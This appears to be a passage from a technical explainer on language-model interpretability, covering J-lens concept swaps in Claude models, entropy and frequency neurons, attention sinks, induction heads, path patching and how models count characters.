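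To see how often swaps work, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 50 factual questions with a known intermediate step. For each question, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success if the answer matching the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

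These rates are high for an edit to only two directions, since the new answer had to be exactly right. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have found some answers without using the intermediate concept, or may have represented the concept along a direction that the J-lens only approximated.

In all three models, swaps succeeded substantially less often with logit-lens or tuned-lens directions than with J-lens directions. Ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses.

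Nanda expects errors in a concept's estimated direction to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, and subtracting more of the direction to compensate also amplifies the error. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence against a reading than a successful intervention is for it.

### Checking for a hidden copy of the answer

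The spider swap would be less impressive if the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8" and the ant direction some of "6", because the swap would then change the answer directly, without a second step of reasoning.

Nanda describes how this could happen with a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for "Paris" may be close to the sum of the direction for "France" and a general direction for capital cities. The model could compute in parallel that the answer relates to France and that it should be a capital, then add the two directions, without having to identify the country before looking up its capital.

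To test this, the team swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only through a hidden copy of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network. Nanda considers this good evidence against both a hidden copy and the parallel account. His group's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B did not find the same gap, so the result may depend on the model or the questions.

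Arithmetic provides a check that doesn't use the J-lens. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the team averaged Opus 4.5's hidden states over many problems where the first step gave 21 and, separately, over others where it didn't. Adding the difference between the averages to the state changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. The same kind of edit for the second result, 42, worked at around 79%, and for the final answer, 49, it worked only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown each number at these same depths.

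Swaps on the same problem in Sonnet 4.5 show most clearly that these directions act as inputs:

| Swap | Answer that the rest of the calculation implies |
|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

Each swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction, though its probability had been negligible before. The first two swaps put in the same number but gave different answers because different steps remained, which could not happen if the direction only made the model more likely to output "63".

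But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture, then store the result in a form that it does.

### One edit, many questions

If "France" works as an input, the same edit should change the results of different calculations. The team wrote prompts that asked for different facts about France, then replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in the same way for each prompt. The model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. Since all the answers changed, they probably depend on a shared representation.

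A larger test used four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each had four items and four types of question, which gave 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. The target's answer became the top prediction in 76 trials, but the results varied greatly between categories:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

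When the team removed twice as much of the source and added twice as much of the target, the total rose to 101. Even at normal strength, the correct answer for the target often moved up the ranking without reaching first place. This suggests that many failed swaps moved the state in the right direction but not far enough.

Swaps also worked better when the original state lined up more closely with the concept's J-lens direction. This alignment was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. A swap changes little when the state contains little of either concept. The France example is therefore good evidence of a shared representation for countries, but it isn't typical of all concepts.

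The failure on number words may occur because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it uses directions that don't line up with the tokens for those numbers. The arithmetic swaps follow a similar pattern but don't show which explanation is right. Editing the numbers given in the prompt had little effect on the first addition, while editing the results the model had computed worked well.

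### Is the argument circular?

The J-lens is defined by effects on words. It assigns a word to every direction it uses, so it could make any model look as if it computes with words. It also picks out directions that affect the output on average, so we would expect editing them to change the output. This objection applies especially to the soccer experiment, because the definition leads one to expect some link between J-lens readings and what a model reports, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge.

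The two-step results are less vulnerable because nothing in the definition of the direction for "ant" guarantees that it will lead the model to answer "6" to a question about legs. They still don't show that word directions are special. The model might represent "spider" along many directions, and editing the others might work just as well.

The team therefore looked for concept directions without using the lens. For an intermediate concept such as China, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the hidden states over these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. This gave a direction for China that doesn't depend on the effect of any word.

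They then used the lens to split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was the best approximation they could build from 25 J-lens directions, and it typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. A similar experiment, on the task of thinking of an item and naming it, split concept directions taken from the model's states just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about" a concept. The J-space part accounted for 6–7% of these directions' variance.

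The team repeated the swaps with each part. For the two-step questions, they counted how often the target's answer came first. For the naming task, they counted how often the target was among the top five predictions:

| What the team swapped | Two-step questions | Naming an item |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept directions | 61% | 59% |
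| The rest | 28% | 5% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The J-space part was much smaller, but swapping it changed the two-step answers about twice as often as swapping the rest. It also worked as well on these questions as swapping the directions taken straight from the lens. For the last row, the team swapped the rest while keeping the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values in later layers. This removed most of the effect of swapping the rest, which suggests that the rest had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

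A concept direction found without the lens contained a part that lined up with a few words, and that part had most of the influence on the answer. This is good evidence against the claim that the words are merely artifacts of the lens.

This test doesn't fully remove the circularity, because the team used the lens to make the split. The J-lens favours directions that strongly affect later layers, so the J-space part should have more influence per unit of variance whether or not its directions correspond to words. A useful control would split the same concept directions along the strongest directions of J, ignoring the vocabulary. If the part along those directions changed as many answers as the J-space part, strong influence on later layers would explain the result without any role for words.

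In the last row, holding the J-space part fixed leaves the original concept in place, so the state contains two conflicting concepts, for example China in the J-space part and France in the rest. The drop to 6% shows that the J-space part usually has the stronger effect when the two conflict, but the rest could still have an effect if the J-space part were neutral.

A direction can also be split into J-lens directions in more than one way, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The procedure builds one split step by step, and the team found elsewhere that it can first select a concept closely related to one that is still forming.

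Nanda suggests why concepts might correspond to words. Many parts of a model need to write and read the same concept, so they must use the same direction for it. Almost any direction would work, but in some texts the model will have to output the word for that concept. Over many texts, training would reinforce the direction that helps with this, while other influences would tend to cancel out. On this account, the J-lens approximates the directions the model uses. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, might find them too.

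A single token is often a poor approximation of a concept. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change the answer. When the team instead swapped the directions for the whole names, using the template lens described earlier, the answer changed to "German". A failed swap may mean that the concept had no suitable token.

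### Comparing methods for controlling output

Researchers can also use interventions to compare lenses with other ways of finding directions. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which predates the J-lens, tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. A probe is a classifier trained to detect a concept in hidden states. The steering vectors were computed from the difference between texts with and without the concept.

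The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga. They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", that a model could plausibly answer while mentioning any of the topics. For each method, they increased the strength of a topic in the hidden state and checked whether the topic's name appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with those of human readers.

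For an edit of a given size, the two lenses were generally the most successful. The exception was a supervised dictionary, trained with labelled concepts, that the team could test only on Gemma. When the text stayed about as coherent as normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Some autoencoder features were also mislabelled. For example, one labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

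The probes detected their topics with 100% accuracy but controlled the output poorly. This supports the case for intervention, because a direction can predict a concept perfectly and still be a poor way to change what the model does. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned patterns that happened to accompany the topics in the training texts.

However, the measure of success favoured the lenses, because a logit-lens direction directly raises the score of its own token and the test checked whether that word appeared. The spider experiment was designed to separate this direct effect from a role in reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that lens directions are good at making models mention a topic, but not that models reason with them.

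Even for this purpose, asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any edit to the hidden states in the three models that could follow instructions. Prompting also generally did better for religious language, gendered language and writing in French. The team couldn't use the logit lens for the French task because they had no suitable set of tokens to represent the language as a whole.

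## Components that change confidence without favouring particular words

A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer change the output a great deal even though their token lists are meaningless. They have no later layers to act through, but they affect the output through the final normalisation, which direct logit attribution holds fixed.

Suppose the toy model divides its final state by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry. For (2, 1, 0) this is 1.29, so the logits are 1.55 for cat, 0.77 for dog and −2.32 for fish. Adding (0, 0, 3), which scores zero for every token, raises the divisor to 2.16 and shrinks the logits to 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. The table compares this with adding (0, 2, 0), which favours dog:

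| Added to (2, 1, 0) | Probabilities (cat, dog, fish) | Entropy | Probabilities with the divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67, 0.31, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.67, 0.31, 0.01 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0.58, 0.36, 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.67, 0.31, 0.01 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0.38, 0.61, 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.32, 0.68, 0.001 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when the model is certain and 1.10 nats when three tokens are equally likely. Adding (0, 0, 3) increases the divisor, which makes the model less confident but leaves the tokens in the same order, because every logit is divided by the same positive number. If the stream's third component is already 3, adding (0, 0, −3) shrinks the divisor and makes the model more confident.

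### Directions the unembedding matrix barely reads

Singular value decomposition finds such directions in a real model. It splits the stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the logits move across the whole vocabulary for a step of length one in that direction. In the toy model, the direction (1, 1, 0) has the largest value, 1.73, and raises cat and dog together while lowering fish. The direction (1, −1, 0) has a value of 1 and raises one of cat and dog while lowering the other. The third direction, (0, 0, 1), has a value of zero.

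The most strongly read directions often favour recognisable groups of tokens. For example, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) found that the strongest direction in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favours punctuation and words such as "the" and "and".

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to nearly zero for about the last dozen of its 768 directions. This is surprising because a model with so many tokens to score might be expected to use every direction it has. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, may contribute. Of two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

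### Entropy neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that changed the model's confidence, and called them entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues later worked out how they operate. They searched the last layer for neurons with long output vectors whose effect on the logits varied little from token to token. Because training penalises large weights, a long vector that barely moves the logits is probably useful in some other way. They selected six such neurons in GPT-2 small, which wrote almost entirely into the dozen directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads.

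To test whether these neurons act through normalisation, the team fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss (its penalty for predicting the next token badly) changed. They did this once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

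The same pattern appeared in other models to varying degrees. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma 2B therefore reached the logits directly, so the term "entropy neuron" only partly describes the neurons in those models.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small lowers the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the top prediction is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. For example, after the fragment "Mes", GPT-2 confidently predicted "otherapy", but the text continued differently, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

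The neuron's effect of lowering confidence is clearest on repeated text, because a model that detects a repetition gives the next word a very high probability. Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they kept the neuron's activation during the second copy from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. With short repeated phrases from ordinary text, it fell by up to 20%.

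The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general rather than to the particular words repeated. Its average activation was about 9 during the second copy. This fell to about 4 when the team forced one of the repetition-detecting attention heads to attend only to the first token. The activation stayed at about 8 when they instead replaced the head's output with its average over many repeated passages, which removes information about particular words.

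A model without normalisation provides a further check. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes removing normalisation from GPT-2 medium by replacing the divisor with a constant and training the model a little further. Fixing the three main entropy neurons at their average activations then had no effect on the loss. Removing normalisation also made the model overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Disabling the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this change, since the other components also had to adapt to unnormalised inputs.

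The same work measured the error that comes from holding the divisor fixed in direct logit attribution. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the attributed effects on the correct token's logit differed from the actual effects by 49% of the actual effects' average size. This error concerns the size of individual logits, not which tokens a head favours.

### Do entropy neurons ever change the answer?

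In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They selected at most 0.2% of the last layer's neurons in each model. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had shorter output vectors than most others, so vector length does not reliably identify entropy neurons in every model.

The team gave the models false statements to copy, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. This changed whether the answer came from the prompt, from the model's own knowledge or from neither in only 0.1–1% of cases. In one case, the prompt said that Kentucky's official language was Japanese. Phi-1.5 originally answered "English", but answered "Japanese" when its entropy neurons were fixed. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had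 come from neither source switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.2% when the team fixed random neurons instead.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, which fits with these neurons' activity on repeated text. But the models always output their most likely token, and Llama's final normalisation has no bias, so rescaling the logits could not have changed any of Llama's answers. Llama's entropy neurons must also have small direct effects on particular words, which can change the answer when the top candidates are almost equally likely.

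In GPT-2, rescaling alone can change the ranking of words, because the final normalisation adds its bias after dividing. A larger divisor shrinks everything except this bias, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that the bias favours common words. Lowering GPT-2's confidence this way therefore moves its predictions towards common words.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

Some neurons shift the model towards or away from common words directly. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues used Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, and counted how often each token appeared in that text. If a neuron adds a times the logarithm of each token's frequency f to the logits, then

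new p(w) ∝ old p(w) × f(w)^a.

Adding 0.1 times each word's log frequency to its logit doubles the odds of a word relative to one that is 1,000 times rarer. The team fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation and measured the effect on the loss, then repeated the test while holding constant the part of the logits that varies with log frequency. For a few neurons, holding that part constant removed much of the effect. The team found similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

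These "token frequency neurons" change the logits of particular words, but they change thousands at once. The top of such a neuron's list would probably be either very common words or very rare strings, and a reader could easily mistake the rare strings for noise.

Even someone who labels a component correctly can easily mistake the direction of its effect. One neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the probabilities of common words and raises those of rare ones, yet it moves the model's predictions closer to the actual word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to predict common words even more often than they occur.

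### Weakly read directions can still decide between words

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that components that write into weakly read directions can affect more than confidence. The study covered seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. For each text, Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other texts. For comparison, he made changes of the same length in random directions.

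With the divisor frozen, the changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. They also changed which token was most likely in 25–48% of texts, depending on the model, while the random changes did so in 10–29%.

The toy model shows how this can happen. If we ignore normalisation, a step of length one along (1, 1, 0) moves the logits most but leaves cat's probability at 0.73, because cat and dog rise together and fish was already unlikely. A step of the same length along (−1, 1, 0) moves the logits less but makes dog the most likely token, with a probability of 0.60. Singular values weight every token equally, while the prediction depends mainly on the few plausible ones. After "She poured the milk into the", it depends mainly on the gap between "cup" and "glass". Xu found that the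 weakest 5% of directions contained several times as much of the difference between the two leading tokens as chance would predict.

In the median text, the weak directions affected the loss about as much as random ones did. The most affected tenth of texts accounted for most of the average difference between the two.

Xu's results are compatible with the existence of entropy neurons. The weakest 5% of directions in his models mostly had singular values that were not close to zero, and the average squared singular value in this group was 31–41% of the average over all directions. The dozen directions in GPT-2 small are a smaller set with much lower values. Directions with singular values near zero can affect the output only through the divisor, while merely weak ones can also settle the choice between two likely words. Both words may be far from the top and bottom of a component's token list,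 so Xu's result is also a reason to check the component's scores for the model's most likely next words.

### Telling a change in confidence from a change in words

Stolfo and colleagues fixed each last-layer neuron in LLaMA2 7B at its average activation over 4,000 tokens of text, then recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the top token changed. The entropy neurons stood out because they had a large effect on entropy and almost none on the top token. The same comparison works for any last-layer component.

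This comparison is not enough by itself, because a neuron that promotes the word already in first place also changes entropy without changing the order. For example, adding (2, 0, 0) to the toy state (2, 1, 0) raises the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.77. Repeating the measurement with the divisor frozen separates the two cases. The effect of (0, 0, 3) then disappears, while that of (2, 0, 0) grows, raising cat to 0.91. Comparing the order of the ten or so most likely tokens also helps, since a component can rearrange the others without affecting the first.

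Entropy neurons are a clear counterexample to claim (b), that the tokens a representation directly favours reveal what it does. They make up a tiny share of the last layer's neurons, so they don't make lists of favoured tokens useless in general. But a meaningless list is not evidence that a neuron is unimportant or that it works through later layers.

These neurons do adjust the output probabilities, so a looser version of the claim is still true. They change the shape of the whole distribution, and the right description of their effect is something like "makes the prediction less certain" or "moves it towards common words". Without such a description, the looser claim is not very informative, since anything that affects the next prediction must change its probabilities somehow.

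### Attention sinks and massive activations

Models also use weakly read directions for attention sinks, which have little to do with confidence. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no token contains information useful to that head. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call the sink.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, traced how this works in Llama 2. An early feed-forward layer in the 13-billion-parameter model writes a very large vector at the first position, almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions. Heads that need a sink attend to this vector, and the last few layers erase it. Cancedda had instead expected models to use these directions to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

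Removing the weakest directions from the stream after an early layer made the model's predictions much worse. Cancedda traced this effect to the first position. When he instead swapped the content of these directions between texts, the first position stayed unchanged, because it is the same in every text, and the large increase in loss disappeared. The increase returned when he removed the directions at the first position only. As long as he kept these directions, he could remove the next-weakest 25% of directions after the thirteenth layer and raise the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

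The large vectors are an example of massive activations, in which a few entries of the hidden state grow to 1,000–10,000 times the typical size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found them in newer models too, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and last until the final two, which cancel them by adding similar values of the opposite sign.

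Massive activations also depend on normalisation for their effect. Their extreme entries dominate the divisor, so normalisation shrinks the other entries and produces almost the same vector whatever the text. Sun and colleagues describe this vector as working like a fixed parameter of the model, which attention heads can use to form a sink.

But sinks don't always need massive activations. Sun and colleagues could suppress either one separately without making the model worse at predicting text. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 greatly reduced the size of the first token's hidden state, but the share of heads that gave this token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. After holding massive activations at ordinary values, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) concluded that whether they cause the sink depends on the model's architecture.

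A token list for the vector at a sink position is misleading because the vector barely changes the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and because later layers cancel it before the model makes its prediction at that position. The vector affects predictions at later positions, where it lets attention heads contribute very little. Middle-layer lens readings at sink positions are therefore best left out of averages over positions.

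## Representations that serve later layers rather than the output

The vector at an attention sink matters only because later heads attend to it. Many other vectors also act through later components but carry information about the text, such as the previous word or the length of the current line. The tokens that such a vector directly makes more likely can be irrelevant to its function.

### How an induction head finds the next word

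A well-understood example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in their 2021 framework. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "dog" followed "cat" earlier, an induction head makes "dog" more likely after the next "cat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, and the two work in three steps:

1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and writes a vector that records which token it was. At "dog", this vector marks the position as coming after "cat".
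2. At the second "cat", the induction head computes a query from the current state and compares it with a key from each position. The mark makes the key at "dog" the best match, so the head puts most of its attention there.
3. The head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "dog".

In the toy model, suppose the text is "cat dog fish cat" and each token's embedding is the same as its row of the unembedding matrix. The earlier head writes its mark in the third number: 3 after "cat", −3 after "dog" and 0 otherwise. When the current token is "cat", the induction head uses this number as its attention score:

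| Position | Token | Mark and attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | dog | 3 | 0.91 |
| 3 | fish | −3 | 0.002 |
| 4 | cat | 0 | 0.05 |

The head averages the first two numbers of the four states using these weights and multiplies the result by 3, which gives (0.26, 2.72). Adding this to the last token's embedding, (1, 0, 0), gives cat a logit of 1.26 and dog a logit of 2.72, so the model predicts "dog".

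The mark, (0, 0, 3), scores zero for every token. But in a real model, its token list might include "cat", since the mark identifies that token. A reader might then conclude that the earlier head makes "cat" more likely, when it makes "dog" more likely two positions later.

The J-lens includes effects on later words, but it is also likely to overlook the mark. In this text the mark raises the probability of "dog", but in another it might raise that of "food" or "flap", depending on what followed "cat" there. These effects mostly cancel when averaged over texts, as the theory of Ostrow and colleagues predicts. This is consistent with a finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that J-lens directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 line up more strongly with the weights that determine what attention heads move than with those that determine where they attend.

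The vocabulary is more useful here when applied to pairs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues combined the earlier head's matrices with the induction head's query and key matrices. This gives a table showing, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the head attends from the first token to a position just after the second. In induction heads, the values tended to be highest when the two tokens were the same, which is the pattern required for the head to attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

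### Measuring one route at a time

Removing the earlier head would show that it matters, but not which later component uses its output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, called path patching, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It requires an original prompt, an altered prompt, a sending head and a receiver, which can be the final logits or a later head's queries, keys or values. The procedure is as follows:

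1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the altered prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the saved one, and let everything after it respond.

Path patching measures the effect of the route from sender to receiver as the change in the logits. If the receiver is the final logits, this is the sender's direct effect, except that Wang and colleagues also let the feed-forward layers' outputs change.

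In the toy example, take "fish dog fish cat" as the altered text. The mark at "dog" is then 0 instead of 3. In the original text, dog leads cat by 1.5 logits, and patching each route changes this lead as follows:

| Route from the earlier head | Change in dog's lead |
|---|---|
| Straight to the final logits | 0 |
| Through the information the induction head copies | 0 |
| Through the induction head's keys | −3.4 |

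The whole effect goes through the keys, so the earlier head's function is to steer attention.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They worked backwards from the final logits and found that three "name mover" heads, which attend to the answer, "Mary", and copy it, had the largest direct effect. Vocabulary projection describes these heads well. When the team passed a name through each head's matrices, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

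The team then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four more, which they called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). These attend to the second "John" and write a vector that makes the name movers attend less to the first one. This raises the score of "Mary", although the four heads neither attend to "Mary" nor write her name. Their output carries information about both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. The position had the larger effect, but no token stands for it, so a list of tokens cannot show it.

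The full circuit has 26 heads. At the end of the sentence, thirteen of them raise or lower the scores of names, though some do so mainly when other heads fail. The other thirteen supply information to later heads. This split comes from one narrow kind of sentence, so it doesn't show how often heads adjust output scores in ordinary text.

### A direction that helps the model avoid its own word

Even a direction that corresponds to a word can work mainly through later layers, as the spider and ant swap showed. In another experiment on Sonnet 4.5, the direction for a word made that word less likely.

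Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and a visit to the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name one that the sentence was not describing. They then ablated the J-lens direction for "France" at different depths. Averaged over 63 such items, the results were:

| Depth of the ablation | Asked to name the concept | Asked to name something else |
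|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Little change | The implied word became about five times as likely |
| 75–92% | The implied word became less likely | The implied word became less likely |

The direction acts like an adjustment to the word's probability in the late layers, but in the earlier layers the model seems to use it to identify which word to avoid. Changes of the same size along the direction for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the state does not explain the result.

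### How much of a hidden state corresponds to words

To estimate how many words a hidden state holds at once, the team rebuilt it from J-lens directions with non-negative weights. They stopped when adding another direction helped no more than a random one would. The median number of directions was close to zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and about 25 in the middle layers. After subtracting what the same number of random directions could explain, these 25 or so directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

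Many active directions can represent one broad concept, so these directions don't represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, but only one or two did in any single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, once the model had read the first few, nearly the whole list appeared in these rankings, including words it had not yet read. When the list moved to a new category, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

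The team also measured how many sparse autoencoder features lie in the J-space. They projected each feature's direction through the J-lens and tested whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. After they excluded features that mainly promote the next token, the share that passed this test peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. One feature that passed was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", and its top tokens included "limit" and "limits".

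Most of the remaining features tracked syntax and other details of the text, such as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. Their top J-lens tokens were unrelated to the text that activated them. The exact share depends on the cutoff and on the autoencoder, which may combine separate representations into one feature.

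The J-space also serves later layers. In the middle of the network, the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output vectors of single neurons only about as much as random ones. The team also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. Removing these heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads, but it reduced the rate at which the model could report a concept the team had planted in its activations from 54% to 9%. The heads' effect on the next token is therefore a poor measure of their importance for a later answer.

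In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts the paper's central claims but is less sure about these structural findings. He calls the evidence largely plausible but suspects that some of it has other explanations or won't generalise to other models.

### Using a fact without using its word

If the model keeps some information outside the J-space, changing the J-space should affect some tasks that use this information and leave others alone. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named. They swapped the directions for the language's name and another language's name, such as "Spanish" and "French", at the tokens of the question:

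| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the team inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's answers about the language, the author and similar facts in almost every trial, but it had little effect on how the model continued the passage or whether it detected the inserted sentence. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks. A correct word in a reading can therefore describe information that the model represents but is not using for the task.

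The team did not edit the hidden states of the passage itself, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words while continuing the text. The same was true when it named an author, which shows that the two tasks depend on different information. But the result does not rule out that J-space content within the passage helps the model continue in Spanish.

A second test used the length of a line in characters, and this time the team applied the swap at every position. In one passage, they replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties:

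| Task | Number words in the J-lens readings | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At even more positions | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | None | Breaks near the right column | Breaks in the same place |

The same pattern held across eleven passages. When the model was continuing the text, swapping number words did not move the line break, but this is weak evidence because there were almost no number words to swap. The correct line breaks are more informative. The model broke its lines in the right place while no number appeared in the readings, so it must have represented the length in some other form.

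The model can also represent a programming language or a grammatical tense separately from the word that names it. When the team told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readings. A classifier that detected the programming language from the rest of the state barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a classifier for tense, while the word "past" ranked far down the J-lens list.

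### How a model counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The team found that it represents the total as a point on a curve that bends through a few dimensions of the hidden state, and that the point moves along the curve as the line gets longer. Several sparse features are each active over a different stretch of the curve, much as some cells in an animal's brain are active when the animal is in a certain place.

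To predict when a new line starts, the model also needs the length of the earlier lines. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that attention heads "twist" the curve to compare that length with the current line's and estimate how much room is left.

A simplified version with a circle shows how this could work. Suppose each character moves a point 3.6 degrees, so that 100 characters go once around. A line of 46 characters is then at 165.6 degrees, and the full width of 50 is at 180 degrees. If a head rotates the current point by 14.4 degrees before comparing it with the full-width point, the two line up at 46 characters, so the head's attention score is highest when four characters remain. At 30 characters, the rotated point is 57.6 degrees away and the score is only 54% as high. Several heads with different rotations could together estimate the remaining space more precisely.

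The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word and makes a line break more likely if the word doesn't fit. The character count therefore affects an output token, but the same count has different effects in different texts. A count of 46 favours a line break if the next word has eight letters and the lines are 50 characters wide, but not if they are 80 characters wide. No fixed list of tokens can describe this effect, and the word "forty-six" would describe only the count, not how the model uses it.

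The team checked the mechanism by intervening on the model. In a separate experiment, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text. Removing the dimensions that held the count had no effect early in training, but as the curve formed, it increasingly hurt the model's predictions and suppressed line breaks.

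In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in how two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape.

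### Does a small share of the variance mean a small role?

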